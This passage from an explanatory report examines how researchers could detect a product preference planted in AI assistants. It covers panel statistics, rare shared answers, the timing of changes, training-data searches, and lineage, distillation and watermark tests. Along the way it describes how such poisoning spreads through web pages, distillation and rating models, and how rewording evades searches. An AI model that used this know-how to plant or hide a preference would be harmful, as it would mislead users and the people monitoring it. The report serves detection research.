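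Skipping a release could increase the number of answers needed to detect a planted preference. In the illustrative model, a preference planted for one generation raised the rate at which other assistants expressed it to 0.130 in the next generation and 0.109 in the one after. Detecting the rise takes about 1,800 answers in each period for the next generation and about 18,000 for the one after.

All these numbers come from one model. A thousand answers from a single assistant measure its own rate well, but they provide almost no evidence about the rest of the industry, because they all come from the same weights. The formula for the effective number of forecasters applies here too. If ten models each answer 106 times, and answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.5, each model's answers count as 106/(1 + 105 × 0.5), or about two independent answers. As a sample of models, the 1,060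 answers therefore count as about 20, and asking each model a million times would not raise that number. A shared base model or training text would lower it further.

A monitor could instead count how many companies' assistants moved toward Brand B. If each were equally likely to move toward or away from it by chance, five companies' assistants would all move in the same direction one time in 16, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Six would do so one time in 32, which is significant. But a well-reviewed new shoe from Brand B could also move all six assistants, so even a significant result wouldn't show that anyone planted the preference.

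### Unusual agreement between some models

When a preference has reached only some of the models, they can be compared with the others. Jo and colleagues calculate a residual correlation that can show which models are unusually alike. They recommend repeating such an analysis with every reasonable null model and, if the results differ, investigating why.

Questions about shoes have no correct answers, so the analogous method is to look for rare answers that two models share. Parikh weights a shared answer by −log₂ of the proportion of all answers that match it. If 60% of answers are Brand B and 2% are Brand F, two models' score rises by 0.7 when both answer Brand B and by 5.6 when both answer Brand F.

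He tested all 5,460 pairs of the 105 models this way, and the result depended on the baseline. The simplest baseline flagged 259 pairs, some of which share rare answers only because both models tend to avoid the most common one. A separate test that allowed for this flagged 515 pairs, but it didn't allow for how far down the list of alternatives each model tends to go. With both habits in the baseline, no pair was flagged, but there were too few questions to rule out links.

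The method is best at finding closely related models, such as the two companies' models for which Kim and colleagues measured an error agreement of 99.87%. It also helps explain a shared preference. If Brand F were better or more popular, other models should favour it too, so a preference that only two models share more likely comes from something those two have in common. Once every model has the preference, the match is no longer rare and the method cannot detect it.

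### Which models changed first

The order in which assistants change can help identify how the preference spread. If it came from web pages, only models whose training data ended after the pages appeared should have it. If it came through distillation, rivals should change only after the release of the model with the planted preference. If it came from search results, every assistant that searches the web should change within days, including old models, and the change should disappear when search is off. A better or more popular shoe would also change the models in order of their training dates, but surveys of runners should then show a similar rise in preference for it.

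Five models can change in 120 different orders, so they would change in exactly the order of their training cut-off dates by chance less than 1% of the time. With three models, this would happen one time in six.

A changed answer in a new release is not enough to show that new web pages caused it. Most providers don't disclose which version of Common Crawl they used, and a page can enter a crawl long before a company trains on it, so the order of events is hard to establish. Post-training can also change a preference by itself. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models that share a pretrained base, V3-0324 and V3.2, and found that their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories.

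### Searching the training text

If the training text is public, researchers can search it for the source of the preference. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a study of test questions that leak into training data, shows that such searches can work. It used a tool called infini-gram to look for maths test problems in the entire training corpus of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. It found a 15-word passage from the middle of the problem for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to contain one. For 25-word passages, which almost never match by chance, it found matches for 77 of 219 problems.

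About 7% to 8% of the passages appeared in the corpus's general web text, and most of the rest came from collections of mathematical material. Similarly, searching only the web crawl for praise of Brand B could miss sample conversations that a developer added separately.

The maths problems were easier to find than a planted preference would be, because the researchers knew their exact wording. Searching for the exact text of one Brand B article would find copies of it, but not fifty articles that each recommended the brand in different words. Searching for the brand name would find those articles, along with every ordinary review that mentions it.

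A search of the training data can also fail because it contains little or no relevant text. Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs of answers from OLMo 3's direct preference optimisation stage for brands that models tend to recommend, such as Brooks instead of Nike. The preferred answer recommended one of these brands in three pairs, and the rejected answer did so in one. Yet this stage made three open models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose these brands.

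Parikh suspects that the models that rated the answers are responsible. For Tülu 3, that model was GPT-4o. When GPT-4o and Tülu's base model recommended different brands, this training stage moved Tülu toward GPT-4o's choice by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh had to use the current version of GPT-4o for this comparison, not the version that rated the answers. This is limited evidence that one developer's model can influence another's recommendations by rating answers about other things. A search for brand names would not detect this influence.

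Researchers can see such an effect because the developers published a copy of each model after every training stage, so they can find the stage at which a change appeared even when they can't find its source. Parikh used these copies to trace the popularity of "serendipity" in the larger OLMo model. The base model gave the word in none of 199 answers, and after supervised fine-tuning it gave the word in 27 of 198. The fine-tuning data included a simulated random-word tool that returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation. Retraining the model without those examples would test whether they caused the change.

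Outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Common Crawl is public, but nobody outside the companies knows which of its pages passed their filters. Asking a model to continue a passage from memory isn't a reliable way to check whether it was trained on that passage. Researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of a set of maths problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. *How Much Is Left Matters* tested two Qwen2.5-Math models that had been further trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and they could complete almost none. These two models may have lost the exact words but kept what they learned from them.

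### Testing whether models share an origin

If five assistants share a preference because their models come from one parent, their agreement is one model's opinion counted five times. Lineage tests look for such a parent. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses a model's unusual mistakes to do this. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method picks 40 that the source model gets wrong. The source model must choose the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The suspect model then answers the 40 questions.

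In one example with 40 selected questions, an assistant built on the source model agreed with the source model on 39, and an unrelated model agreed on 10. With 40 random questions, the numbers were 32 and 21, so selecting the questions made the difference much clearer.

The researchers tested 770 pairs of openly released models. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones, while four older methods found between 7% and 19%. One of the older methods, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), had originally found 80% to 90% of related models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were related. It did worse in the new test largely because of how the researchers posed the questions. When they used plain text for every model, the older methods did much better, and the best found 81.6%. Error rates from one setup therefore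 may not hold in another.

Distillation is harder to detect because the student may have its own weights and share only some text with the teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how well the suspect model predicts text from each possible teacher, compared with an earlier version of the same model:

$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{suspect}}$$

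Here *ℓ* is the average of −log *p* per token, which training lowers. Suppose the suspect's *ℓ* is 1.10 on Teacher A's text and 0.80 on Teacher B's. The lower value for Teacher B may only mean that its text is simpler. If the suspect's earlier version had values of 1.40 and 0.85, the suspect improved by 0.30 on Teacher A's text and only 0.05 on Teacher B's, which points to Teacher A.

The researchers trained 24 students on the answers of three teachers and kept the 19 that improved. Their method chose the right teacher from four candidates every time. Without the student's earlier version, the plain probabilities identified the right teacher for only two of the 19. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, though nobody outside Alibaba can confirm this.

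These tests covered only students that had a single teacher and trained on its answers last. The method also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to particular text, which many commercial services don't supply. Choosing the right teacher from a list that contains it is easier than deciding whether a model had a teacher at all.

A company can make distillation of its own models easier to detect by watermarking their text. A secret key slightly influences each word choice, which readers can't see but the holder of the key can test for. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermark Basins* that models trained on such text keep a trace of the key. Their test converts a suspect model's answers into the weight changes that the same text would cause in a small reference model. It removes the changes that text from unwatermarked models also causes, then compares the rest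 with the real key and many decoy keys. The chance that the real key fits better than 999 decoys by luck is one in 1,000.

| Test | Models it should detect | Share detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | Models with the same parent | 87.8% | 1% |
| The four older methods in the same comparison | Models with the same parent | 7% to 19% | 1% |
| Chang and colleagues, easiest watermark to detect | Students of a watermarked model | 79% | 0.1% |
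| Chang and colleagues, hardest watermark to detect | Students of a watermarked model | 45% | 0.1% |
| Earlier watermark test, easiest and hardest | Students of a watermarked model | 29% and 1.3% | 0.1% |

The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose someone tests 1,000 suspect models, ten of which share a parent with the source. At Stemma's rates, the test would flag about nine of the ten and about ten unrelated models, so about half the accusations would be wrong. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn that the scores are statistical evidence and should never be the only basis for an accusation.

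Only the company that holds the key, or someone it authorises, can run the watermark test. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. The campaigns that Anthropic dates all took place earlier, so this watermark can't be used to tell whether they succeeded. The researchers also trained their student models on mathematical reasoning. Finding the watermark in a rival's maths answers wouldn't establish that its shoe advice came from Claude, and further training on other text can hide the watermark.

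Other tests check whether a model was trained on particular examples. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify which questions a developer used for distillation. On one dataset, its method ranked a used question above an unused one 85.5% of the time, while older measures did worse than chance. An accurate enough test of this kind might show whether a model was trained on a certain set of shopping conversations.

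Combining many weak signals can make detection easier. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, compared 50 distilled models with 50 independent ones. Any single answer barely distinguished the two groups, but combining the signals from a whole set of questions separated them perfectly. According to the study, the combined score doesn't by itself limit false alarms. Perfect separation in the laboratory therefore doesn't provide a safe threshold for accusing a company.

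A developer can also use its training records to test whether a suspect model descends from its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents such a test, which relies on later training examples partly overwriting the effects of earlier ones. Because the order of the examples is random, a suspect model whose text reflects the developer's order probably descends from the developer's model.

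### Why none of these methods establishes intent

The four possible explanations for the shoe recommendation were quality, popularity, a common source and planting. The methods differ in which of these they can count against:

| Method | What it can count against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of people | Popularity, if few people recommend Brand B | Quality, a common source, planting |
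| Repeated questions | Quality and popularity, if the models change but the shoe and public opinion don't; a particular campaign, if the preference is older | A common source, planting |
| Rare agreement between some models | Quality and popularity, which should affect the other models too | A common source, planting |
| Order of change | A particular source, if a model changed before it could have learned from it | Any source that fits the dates |
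| Search of the training text | Popularity, if few pages recommend Brand B; a particular page, if it is absent | Planting, and sources in other words |
| Lineage and distillation tests | None of the four alone | All four, as reasons for the first model's preference |

None of these methods can rule out quality for certain. That takes someone who tests the shoes.

Tests of the models or their training text can't establish that a shared preference was planted. Suppose fifty people post praise of Brand B on running forums because they like the shoe. Now suppose the maker instead pays fifty people to post exactly the same words on the same days. Crawlers would collect identical pages in both cases, and any model trained on them would have the same chance of learning any given preference, so the tests would give the same results.

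Evidence of intent has to come from outside the tests, such as payment records, leaked messages or signs that one person controls the accounts. The tests can still help investigators decide where to look. If a panel shows that a change happened in the spring, and a search of the training text finds a cluster of new accounts that praised Brand B that winter, an investigator can ask the forums who opened them.

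### Who monitors for this now

Parikh's census comes closest to a public panel. It has had three versions so far, and all of its questions and answers are online. It asks about brands in only a few categories, and Parikh lists as future work a public archive and monitor that would repeat it for every release. His separate study of brand recommendations covers a single period of less than two weeks. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a dashboard of models' values, which according to Parikh shows that models rank things in nearly the same order. Gumshoe.ai and similar firms track how often assistants mention brands. Their data might show a sudden rise for Brand B, but they collect it for marketing, not to detect planted preferences.

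AI companies mostly watch for rivals who collect their models' answers. Rawat and colleagues say these defences rely on information about the requests, such as IP addresses, and not on how models trained on the answers behave. Researchers at Meta wrote the watermark study, and one of Rawat's co-authors works at OpenAI, so the companies are also interested in testing finished models. But their aim is to show that someone copied a model, so they have less reason to check whether their own assistants picked up a preference from someone else's. There may be no organisation that regularly checks assistants from different companies for a shared planted preference.
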